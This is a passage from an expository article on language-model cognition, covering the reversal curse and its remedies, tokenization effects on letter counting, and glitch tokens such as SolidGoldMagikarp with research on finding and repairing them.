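The effect also appeared with instructions. Llama models trained on instructions like "Answer *question* with *answer*" gave the specified answer more than 80% of the time on questions they had not practised. When the instructions put the answer before the question, the models did so less than 7% of the time.

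### Celebrities' parents

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned during its ordinary training. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it answered 79% of these questions correctly. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs it had identified and asked for a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

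This result is much better known than the one with invented celebrities, but it is weaker evidence. The two percentages come from different sets of questions. The researchers asked the reverse question only about pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so forward accuracy on those pairs is 100% by design. But the scoring was lenient, because GPT-4 had ten attempts at each reverse question, partly because it might name a sibling, and needed only one correct answer.

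The parents are also less famous than their children. Someone who can name a celebrity's mother might not recognise her name on its own, and several people may share it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, so the experiment can't show that order caused the gap. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

*The Reversal Curse* also tested whether the results could be explained by post-training that had made GPT-4 reluctant to reveal information about private individuals. Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

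### Why learning "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

Next-token prediction gives a simple explanation. If A and B are single tokens, the loss that training tries to reduce for the sentence "A is B" is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{A}) - \ln p(\text{is} \mid \text{A}) - \ln p(\text{B} \mid \text{A is})$$

The last term rewards the model for predicting B after A. No term rewards it for predicting A after B, because B has not yet appeared when the model predicts A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about B to the model's internal state for A. Nothing in the loss requires the update to change the state for B too, although it would make sense for it to do so.

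The weights may still contain enough information to answer the reverse question. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{A} \mid \text{B}) = \frac{p(\text{B} \mid \text{A})\,p(\text{A})}{\sum_{\text{A}'} p(\text{B} \mid \text{A}')\,p(\text{A}')}$$

where the sum runs over all the people A′ who might fit the description. Suppose there are 30 equally likely celebrities, and a model gives a description a probability of 50% after the right name and 1% after each of the others. Someone who tried all 30 names and applied the formula would give the right one a probability of 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the reverse answer can be recoverable from forward knowledge. A model that answers immediately does not carry out this search. A reasoning model could try something similar by writing down candidates and checking each one, provided it thought of the right name.

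A model could also have learned from its training text that people often state a fact in both orders, so a document that contains "A is B" should make "B is A" more likely elsewhere. Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a failure to learn this rule and apply it to new facts.

### The same facts in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) more directly compared the two ways of giving a model information. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts about the invented celebrities or put all of those facts in its prompt. The model then had to choose the correct name from four options. It was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

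Guessing among four names would give 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. It always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the description, so it avoided names that had appeared only at the start of a sentence. Fine-tuning therefore failed to teach the reverse fact and also gave the model a misleading bias.

The contrast was smaller with other material. When the facts were unrelated comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", having them in the prompt still helped, but less. When the facts belonged to a connected system of categories and properties, the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model can use related facts to reach the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds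 without reversing anything. An experimenter who uses real facts may therefore underestimate the reversal curse.

### Latent learning

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments with rats in the early twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went quickly to the right place when they later became hungry or thirsty. They had learned where the food and water were before they needed either. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a network's weights mostly fails to produce this kind of learning. Training stores information in a form suited to the current task, and the network can't use that information later for a sufficiently different task.

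Researchers trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 statements about invented entities and on the reversals of 19,800 of them, which gave it ample evidence that the relations were reversible. It still scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training, although it could recall the forward facts and could reverse a statement given in its prompt.

The same thing happened with codes. A model could recite a code table and could encode a message when the table was in the prompt, but without the table it could not use entries it had never practised using. Agents trained to find certain objects in a maze were also poor at finding other objects they had often passed.

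People can recall a particular past event (episodic memory) and use its details for a new purpose. To give the model something similar, the researchers placed the relevant training document in its prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. The model then answered the new reversals very well. But this worked only if the training data included documents that stated a relation in both directions, which taught the model how to use information in its context. Without those documents, accuracy on the new reversals was about 12%.

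The experiment shows what a model could do with a good memory for individual documents, but the researchers chose the relevant document. A complete system would have to find the document itself. That might be easy for "Who taught Aristotle?", where a search for "Aristotle" would find the right sentence, and much harder when the question and the document share no words.

### Order or meaning

A model might fail on reversed questions because it doesn't know that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on invented family relationships, so they knew exactly what each model had read. After training on "A is the father of B", a model can face four kinds of question:

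| Question | Answer | Requires the inverse relation? | Requires the reverse order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | No | No |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | No |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Yes |
| B is the son of whom? | A | Yes | Yes |

The second and third questions distinguish the two explanations. To answer "Who is the son of A?", the model has to use the relation between sons and fathers, but it can still go from A to B as in training. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training sentence but requires going from B to A.

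With suitable training, the models answered the second kind of question correctly more than 95% of the time, but they were far less accurate on questions that reversed the order. The gap was as large for relations such as "friend", which mean the same in both directions, as for "father" and "son". "A is a friend of B" has no separate inverse for a model to misunderstand, so the order of the names must be responsible for the gap.

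The training data also included people's jobs, with the person first in some sentences and the job first in others. The models recalled these facts equally well in both directions. This supports the same explanation, because the models had been trained to make both predictions.

The evidence is strong for the small models in the study, which were trained only on sentences built from templates. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether order explains reversal failures in models pretrained on ordinary text, where gaps in the models' understanding of a relation could also contribute to these failures.

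In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025; a different pair from the Wang and Sun who studied interference) propose a deeper cause. They suggest that a model does not form one consistent representation of a person or thing, and that its representations of different concepts are entangled. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the difficulty of tying separate pieces of information to a single concept the binding problem. This explanation is compatible with an effect of order. If a model represents Daphne Barrington differently when she is the subject of a sentence and when she is the answer to a question, what it learns about her in one role may not carry over to the other.

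### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once in reverse order with names and similar phrases kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Lampinen and colleagues instead had a model rephrase and reverse the facts while they were in its prompt, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the invented celebrities rose almost to the level reached with the facts in the prompt. Students do something similar when they practise a fact in both directions, though they have to decide in advance which versions will be useful.

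Ma, Huang and colleagues tried to avoid training on reversed facts at all. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages. Besides the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, the model learned two statements that add no information:

- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
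- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then had to name Bob's wife. Its accuracy rose from about zero to about 50%. The idea is that the model learns to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike, since both have the name Bob. It has learned that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so it may infer that Bob's wife is Alice.

The result depended on the exact wording and on the length of the names. When "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the first statement, the model never learned the reverse fact. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a number that formed a single token, but only 10% when each name had three tokens. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

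These results refute the claim that a model trained on next-token prediction can answer reversed questions only if it has seen the reversed facts. But a remedy whose success depends on the length of a name does not give a model the general understanding that a person has. Someone who knows that Bob is Catalina's husband can name Bob's wife as easily as if her name were shorter.

### Models that fill in gaps

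Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task, compared with 0% for Llama. More recent work has focused on masked diffusion models, which learn to restore words hidden at random and can generate text in any order.

When a masked diffusion model trains on "A is B" with A hidden, it has to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this does not fully explain why the training helps. The gap comes before B in training, as in "___ is B", but after B in the reversed question, as in "B is ___". Practice on the first does not automatically help with the second.

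They explain the transfer with a model that has only one layer. The support that B gives to the answer A is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{support for A from B} = \alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here, *Y* is how strongly B suggests A, and *α* is the attention weight from the gap at position *i* to B at position *j*. In many modern models, position affects only *α*. Training on "___ is B" increases *Y*, and the model can use the same *Y* for "B is ___" as long as it still attends to B.

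Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models on pairs of letters in a single order, with filler symbols around them. Masked diffusion models got 34% to 56% of reversed questions right, depending on sequence length, while ordinary next-token models got none. Both were nearly perfect in the forward direction.

They then changed how the diffusion model represents position. When the model added position to the representation of each letter, reverse accuracy was 12% for sequences of ten symbols. With RoPE, a common method that uses position only in attention, accuracy was 43%. With ALiBi, a method that changes attention even less when the order is reversed, it was almost 100%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because changing one component changed the results as predicted.

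In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, training on forward facts steadily raised the probability of the correct reverse answer, but that probability stayed below that of the forward answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also notes that recent analyses find reversal failures in such models. Letting a model use context from both directions therefore reduces the reversal curse but does not remove it.

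### One fact or two

A person who knows that Alice is married to Bob seems to know one fact and can use it in both directions. A model that can name both Alice's spouse and Bob's spouse might do the same, or it might have stored two separate associations, from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Alice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

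They compared two methods of training models to fill in gaps. The first used models like BERT, which can use the text on both sides of a gap. The second trained an ordinary next-token model on a sentence with a gap, followed by the complete sentence. Both kinds of model learned the test facts in only one order. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the source, which is the A in "A is B" and the answer to the reversed question.

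| Facts | BERT-style model | Next-token model with gaps | Either model, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that these methods work only if the model is trained to recover A, and that looking in both directions doesn't help without that training. But this condition may not apply to every method. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the model had to produce "Alice" only when "Alice" was already in the question, and it still learned to answer about half of the reversed questions.

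Coda-Forno and colleagues next examined the models' internal states as they answered forward and reversed questions about 20 facts. The two states were far apart, although one would expect them to be fairly similar if the model had stored a single fact. A consistent transformation might still have linked the states, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether a step between two states led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. In one kind of model, the classifier couldn't tell reversals from unrelated facts, and in the other it mostly confused them with other facts about the same source.

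These results suggest that the models stored two separate entries. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear link remains possible. The two states could also differ even if they draw on the same stored fact, because each case requires a different answer.

The analysis by Jeon and colleagues is also compatible with two entries. Forward and reversed questions share the stored association from B to A, which the model uses wherever the gap is. The model stores the association from A to B as a different number, which it learns separately when B is hidden.

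*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes earlier work that found a similar asymmetry when researchers edited a fact in a model's weights. The forward answer changed, but the reverse answer stayed the same. Someone who corrects a model's mistake this way should check both directions.

### What to expect from current assistants

These experiments don't show how often today's commercial assistants fail to reverse a fact. Most of them used small or older models, fine-tuned on invented facts. The celebrity-parent test used a commercial product, but it was GPT-4 in 2023, and the example of Tom Cruise's mother has since become too famous to be a useful test.

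The problem would also be hard to notice in ordinary use. Training text usually states well-known facts in both orders, and an assistant that searches the web can put the relevant page in its context. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more training data alone will not solve the problem, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Failures should therefore be most common for obscure facts that nearly always appear in the same order.

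To test an assistant, a researcher could collect such facts, turn off web search, and ask each question in both directions. The better-known name should come first in half of the facts, so that fame does not always favour the same direction. The researcher should also compare immediate answers with answers after reasoning. If reasoning closes the gap between directions, the model can search its forward knowledge for the answer, but that would not mean that it stores facts as people do.

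### People and other animals

Psychologists have studied recall in both directions with pairs of unrelated words. After learning a pair such as "table–cloud", people are usually about as good at recalling "table" from "cloud" as "cloud" from "table". Work by Michael Kahana in 2002 also suggests that someone who can recall a given pair in one direction can usually recall it in the other. This is what we would expect if people store the pair as a unit.

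For a fair comparison with models, people must not have practised the reverse direction. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) reports that nearly all earlier demonstrations of reverse learning in people had either trained some pairs backwards by accident or shown both items at the same time. In the new experiments, participants learned which item to choose when they saw another. One experiment removed explicit rewards for backward pairings, and a second also left a one-second gap between the two items. Participants still showed robust evidence of learning the reverse associations.

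These participants could have rehearsed the pairs backwards in their heads, which a model can't do during ordinary training. If they did, some of their success would come from something like the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues added. An experimenter could test this by giving participants a distracting task while they learn.

People do have trouble recalling longer sequences backwards. Berglund and colleagues note anecdotally that we recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and they cite studies in which people found backward recall of lists harder. But a person asked which letter comes before Q can find the answer by running through "M, N, O, P, Q". People are slower and make more mistakes in the harder direction, whereas the fine-tuned models got almost nothing right. Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect this stark in people.

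Failing to reverse an association distinguishes the models from people, but it is not unique to machines, and other animals may be closer to the models. Berglund and colleagues cite research indicating that primates often fail to transfer what they learned in one temporal order to the opposite order. The title of one study they cite calls reversible symbolic reference "a potential singularity of the human brain". Many attempts to show this kind of symmetry in animals have failed, although the outcome can depend on the training procedure.

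### A different mind, way of learning or memory

The reversal curse is among the clearest differences between the errors people make and the errors language models make. An adult who had learned 30 facts well enough to answer 97% of forward questions would hardly ever get every reversed question wrong. If a model does, the likelihood ratio gives strong evidence against the hypothesis that it learned and recalled those facts by a human-like process.

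The reversal curse is much weaker evidence about how a model reasons with facts in its prompt. The same models reverse statements in their prompts almost perfectly, and Zhu and colleagues' models could infer sons from fathers. The claim that language models "don't understand that if A is B then B is A" is therefore too broad, because it wrongly predicts that they would also fail when the statement is in the prompt.

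The remedies suggest that the reversal curse comes from the way models learn. Changing the order of the training text or the words that a model has to predict can turn complete failure into partial or even perfect success. But a human-like result on the reversed questions would not show that the model now learns as people do, because it might have learned each direction separately. Following Kahana's approach, a researcher could check whether the facts that a model recalls forwards are also the ones it recalls in reverse, after allowing for how often each appeared in training. If success in one direction only weakly predicted success in the other, the model would differ from people even if its accuracy was the same in both.

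Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal curse to models lacking something like episodic memory. Their retrieval experiment supports this, but the evidence from animals is mixed. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for episodic memory, impairs latent learning in some studies but not in others. But people can also reverse facts without remembering when they learned them. For example, few people who can name the first woman in space remember the lesson or book they learned it from. They might still have needed episodic memory earlier, if recalling that lesson or book let them think about the fact in new ways and store the results.

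This version of the explanation can be tested in patients with damage to the hippocampus, who can sometimes learn new facts slowly, through many repetitions. If episodic memory makes human knowledge reversible, these patients should have unusual difficulty with reversed questions about those facts. If they answer them easily, a lack of episodic memory can't be the whole reason that models fail.

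## Testing how the model reads text: letter counting and glitch tokens

The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve something a model has learned. A model can also fail at an earlier stage, because of how the tokenizer converts text into tokens. It may miscount the letters in a common word or be unable to repeat a string that a child could copy, which looks bizarre in a system that writes fluent essays.

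### How byte-pair encoding hides letters

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Before training the model, developers run the BPE algorithm on a sample of text. It starts from single characters (or, strictly, the bytes that encode them), finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often and merges that pair into a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

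Suppose the sample contains only the words "tea" (six times), "team" (five times) and "meat" (four times):

| Step | Most frequent pair | "tea" | "team" | "meat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | t e a | t e a m | m e a t |
| 1 | e + a (15 times) | t ea | t ea m | m ea t |
| 2 | t + ea (11 times) | tea | tea m | m ea t |
| 3 | tea + m (5 times) | tea | team | m ea t |

To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "team" becomes one token and "meat" becomes three. The model receives only each token's number in the vocabulary. If a, e, m and t are numbers 1 to 4 and the merged pieces are 5 to 7, the model receives "team" as 7 and "meat" as 3, 5, 4, with no number in common even though the words have the same four letters.

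The model looks up each token's number in a table to get a list of values called the token's embedding. Training adjusts these values according to how the token is used, but nothing requires the embedding of "team" to record that the word contains an m. A model can still learn this, because its training text includes misspellings, abbreviations and words spelled out letter by letter. But it has to learn each token's spelling separately, much as people learn the gender of French nouns.

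Real vocabularies are far larger. Mistral 7B has 32,000 entries, and OpenAI's open-weight models have 201,088, according to the company's *gpt oss* documentation. Many common words are single tokens, often including the preceding space.

### Counting letters

In 2024, asking chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry" became a popular way to expose their mistakes, and many answered two. The question is now all over the web, so a better test uses many words that are less well known as examples.

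Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, took about a thousand tokens of five to ten characters from the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 and asked the 8-billion-parameter version how often the most common letter occurred in each. They then changed only the tokenization. The vocabulary also contains single letters, so an experimenter can feed "strawberry" to the model as ten one-letter tokens without changing the text or the weights. They tried the same method on three other tasks:

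| Task | Correct with the usual tokens | Correct with other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words whose initials form a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first three tasks used single characters. For arithmetic, the researchers changed how the digits were grouped. Llama's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Splitting from the right, as commas do, gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, so the last group is always units, the one before it thousands, and so on. This change nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

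The letter-counting result only partly supports the usual explanation that models fail because tokens hide individual letters. With every letter in its own token, Llama still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so it must also have had trouble counting. But the seven-point gain may understate how much access to the letters helps, because single-letter input is unfamiliar and itself lowers accuracy. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and text-editing tasks, the same change lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7%, though some of those tasks involve editing whole words, where single letters don't help.

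Typing spaces or hyphens between the letters can have a similar effect, because it usually gives each letter its own token. The model can also separate the letters itself by spelling out the word before counting. The task then has two parts, recalling the spelling and counting items in the context, which an experimenter can score separately. If the spelling is correct but the total is wrong, the model made a counting error. If the model correctly counts the letters in a wrong spelling, this suggests that the problem is its knowledge of the token.

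Models from 2026 still make errors of this kind when they answer immediately. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to count the characters in every entry of their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B was right for at least 88% of entries and Gemma-4-31B for at least 86%. Counting all the characters in a string is a different task from counting how often one letter appears, and many vocabulary entries are short, so these figures don't show an improvement on Llama's 66.5%.

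People also miss letters. When asked to cross out every t in a passage, they often overlook the one in "the", probably because they read such a common word as a unit. But they can look again and find it, while a model that receives "strawberry" as one token has no separate letters in its input to check until someone, perhaps the model itself, writes them out.

### Text cut in unusual places

If a model knew words only as whole tokens, cutting them differently should make a prompt unreadable. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and reading comprehension among other things. They cut the words either at random places or into single characters, and calculated how much of its usual score each model kept:

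| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models were not trained on text split this way, so Qwen's results suggest that it has learned enough about the spelling of its tokens to recognise a word from unfamiliar pieces. OLMo's results are weaker evidence of this, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On one set of easy science questions, OLMo's score fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

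Post-training strongly affected how models responded to prompts split into single characters. Base models produced garbled text. One of them, asked for a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear", but it had apparently understood that someone was talking about having guests at home, since it went on to mention them. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that base models and assistants both understand such prompts but perceive them as full of spelling mistakes. A base model imitates the mistakes because it continues the text in the same style, whereas an assistant can answer in normal English because it has learned to treat the request and the reply as separate turns.

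This tolerance concerns the meaning of a text. Exact spelling is more fragile, as the repair experiments on glitch tokens show.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported a set of strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token that starts with a space. When asked to repeat one of these strings, the models would produce a different word, avoid the request or insult the user. Many of the strings also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the answer should always be the same. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed.

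Readers discussing *SolidGoldMagikarp* soon traced several of the strings to usernames on a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. If the text used to build the tokenizer included these comments, BPE would have merged the usernames into single tokens. If the developers then left the comments out of the model's training text because there was nothing to learn from them, the model would almost never have seen those tokens. This is the readers' reconstruction, not OpenAI's account, but it fits the mechanism that later research confirmed.

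GPT-4 had the problem too. Simon Willison, a software developer, reports that when asked to repeat " davidjl", GPT-4 wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string has its own token and probably comes from the name of a member with 163,477 posts on the counting forum. The model seems to have had some information about the letters, but not enough to reproduce them.

Such behaviour may occur because the model does not register the token, though it invites psychological descriptions. One of the discoverers admitted that it was hard not to treat the phenomenon as an object of psychological study, because the tokens seemed to be "triggering" GPT-3. Another reader asked ChatGPT what a certain Japanese string meant, and ChatGPT replied that the question lacked information. This looks like evasion, but when the reader asked it to repeat the original question, it wrote only "What is?", which suggests that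 it had not registered the string.

### How researchers find under-trained tokens

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a way to search a model's weights for glitch tokens. The method works because training affects rare tokens differently from common ones.

A token's input embedding receives useful updates only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise it either keeps the value it started with or shrinks towards zero, because many training methods continually reduce the size of the weights. The length of the embedding is therefore a clue. Models also have output embeddings, which they use to calculate the probability of each possible next token. These change at every step, and tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, then measure how far each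 other token's embedding points away from that average:

$$\text{distance}_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

Here, *e_i* is the output embedding of token *i* and *u* is the average for unused tokens. A distance near 0 means the token looks unused.

The researchers then test the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. They use repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next, and confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%. To check whether testing only 2% misses many under-trained tokens, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo, a model with public training data. They confirmed 191, compared with 175 from the suspicious 2%. The clues also closely tracked how often each token occurred in OLMo's training text.

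Comparing models that share a tokenizer gives good evidence about what causes glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same text, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 178 in the main survey. Likewise, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in two other models that use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. A string becomes a glitch token in a particular model when that model has it as a token but was rarely trained on it.

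Usernames are one source of glitch tokens. Another is the intermediate pieces that BPE merges into longer tokens, which stay in the vocabulary even if they hardly ever occur alone. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for " TheNitromeFan", a username, and another for " TheNitrome", which is of little use except as a step towards the first.

Others have since tried to find glitch tokens without prompts. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, recovered a well-known Chinese one in GPT-OSS-120B by analysing its output weights, without running the model. Recovering one known token doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise in a search for unknown ones.

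### How many tokens are glitch tokens

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues reported rates more than ten times as high because they used a much wider definition. For every token in a model's vocabulary, they asked the model to repeat the string exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. If the model failed any of these tasks, they classified the token as a glitch token. By this standard, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's were glitch tokens.

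The paper also gives the number of failures under narrower definitions, from which one can work out how much each task adds:

| Definition | Llama 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on repetition prompts (Land and Bartolo, Llama 3) | 556 (0.4%) | Not tested |
| Fails to repeat the string | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
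| Fails to repeat, spell or count it | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

The spelling and counting tasks nearly double the total for Llama and raise it by about three quarters for Qwen. Many of the added tokens may be usable. A model that can repeat a string but miscounts its characters has the ordinary trouble with letters, and a chatbot finding two r's in "strawberry" doesn't make the word a glitch token. Tang and colleagues reply that each model passed the counting test on at least 80% of its vocabulary, which suggests that the failures depend on the particular token. But they may depend only on the token's length, since a model that counts badly would still get most short strings right.

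The larger gap is between the first two rows. Both concern repetition, but the second has about 21 times as many tokens. Land and Bartolo tested Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, and only the most suspicious tokens, but the check on OLMo suggests that a full search would not have added many. The difference in criteria matters more. Land and Bartolo counted a token as under-trained only if it remained almost impossible for the model to produce, while a single answer that didn't match the string byte for byte was enough to fail the repetition task. Tang and colleagues also included tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out.

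The higher figures therefore describe how often models mishandle single vocabulary entries when they must answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens and, for the Qwen models, with reasoning switched off. They are not estimates of how many tokens resemble " SolidGoldMagikarp", so quoting 17% without the definition is very misleading.

Still, many glitch tokens cause failures outside spelling tests. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models on three tasks, which were answering questions about named things, copying, and completing code. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one task. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described an icon library.

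### Repairing a token without changing the model

That example suggests a remedy. If the model can't handle a token, it can receive the same string as several better-known tokens instead.

The simplest way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge that creates it. When Tang and colleagues tried this, they repaired 37% of Llama's glitch tokens and 41% of Qwen's, but broke so many normal tokens that the total number of failures rose. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen, but its merge is also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the merge, "Infrastructure" reached the model in three pieces and failed the tests. The models in Zheng and colleagues' study could usually answer questions about text split into unfamiliar pieces, but these tests were stricter because they required the model to reproduce and spell a particular string.

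*GlitchPatch* leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces only the glitch token's number in the prompt. For each glitch token, a program lists ways to build the same string from normal tokens, then tries up to eight of the most promising on twelve prompts about repetition, spelling and length. It scores each replacement by

$$U = \frac{\text{prompts fixed}}{12} - 2\,\frac{\text{prompts broken}}{\text{prompts passed before}} - 0.02\,\frac{\text{tokens added}}{8}$$

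Suppose the original token passes six of the twelve prompts. A replacement that fixes five of the six failures, breaks none of the successes and adds two tokens scores about 0.41. One that fixes all six failures but breaks one success scores only 0.16. The scoring therefore favors a reliable improvement over a larger but riskier one. A replacement must also pass several checks before the system adopts it.

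Across the ten models, the method repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. It also raised average accuracy on the three practical tasks from 45.2% to 67.8%. The method does not alter normal tokens, so none got worse. Under the narrow definition, which counts only failures to repeat a token, it still repaired 82% of glitch tokens, so the result does not depend on the disputed spelling and counting tasks.

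This is strong evidence that most of the failures depend on how the string is split into tokens, because the text and the weights stay the same and only the token numbers change. But the 85% repair rate comes from choosing the best of several replacements for each token. When Tang and colleagues always split a glitch token into the two pieces it came from, they repaired only 38% to 44% of the tokens in the three models they tried. Splitting it into single characters repaired at most 54%, even with no limit on the number of tokens added. Separating the letters was therefore not enough to repair about half of the glitch tokens, just as it was not enough to make Llama count letters reliably.

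### Reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one online report for each. Only the GPT-5 report shows a glitch token.

That report is Finke (2025), *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The answer was close in meaning to the original word but reproduced none of its text. Finke chose the word by examining the embeddings of OpenAI's open-weight models, reasoning that GPT-5 uses essentially the same vocabulary.

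Finke also asked GPT-5 to translate Chinese tokens that seem to come from spam, often for lotteries and gambling. Of the 49 tokens listed, GPT-5 got 19 wrong on all four attempts. Claude 4 translated them all correctly, which is a useful control because it shows that a model can recover their meaning. Surprisingly, these tokens had unusually large embeddings rather than small ones. A reader of the post cautioned that embedding size reflects many things besides how often a token appeared in training, so it can help identify candidate glitch tokens but can't replace testing the model's behaviour.

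The source for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". A model can get stuck repeating its own output even when the tokens are ordinary, and the title doesn't attribute the loop to any particular token.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different phenomenon in Claude. The prompt is only the words "see the below" and a dash. Claude Opus 5 responded with text that looked like somebody else's prompt and, when asked about it, claimed that the user had written it. Hruss at first suspected a leak from other users' conversations, but came to think that Claude was acting like a base model and completing what looked like an unfinished message. A second account, *What Claude Saw Below*, also attributes the effect to a prompt that implies more text will follow and then stops. The prompt's words are among the most common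 in English, so poorly trained embeddings can't explain the effect. Claude seems to have lost track of whose turn it was, a distinction that Zheng and colleagues found assistants learn in post-training.

Finke's tests and the experiments on models with public weights are still good evidence that glitch tokens persist in recent models. But neither of the other two reports is evidence that GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5 has them.

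### A faulty input or an alien mind

The way models read is alien in the sense that a psychologist who knew only about people would not predict that a system could explain a joke but not repeat "davidjl". It is less clear whether we can also learn anything from this about how models reason.

A mind that reasons exactly as people do, but receives each word as a number, would also fail to repeat a word if it had never learned what that word's number stands for. Failure on a glitch token is about as probable for this mind as for one that reasons in some alien way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the failure hardly changes the odds between them. A commenter in the discussion of *SolidGoldMagikarp* compared a glitch token to an extra eye facing the inside of your skull, which had never sent a signal until researchers shone a light on it.

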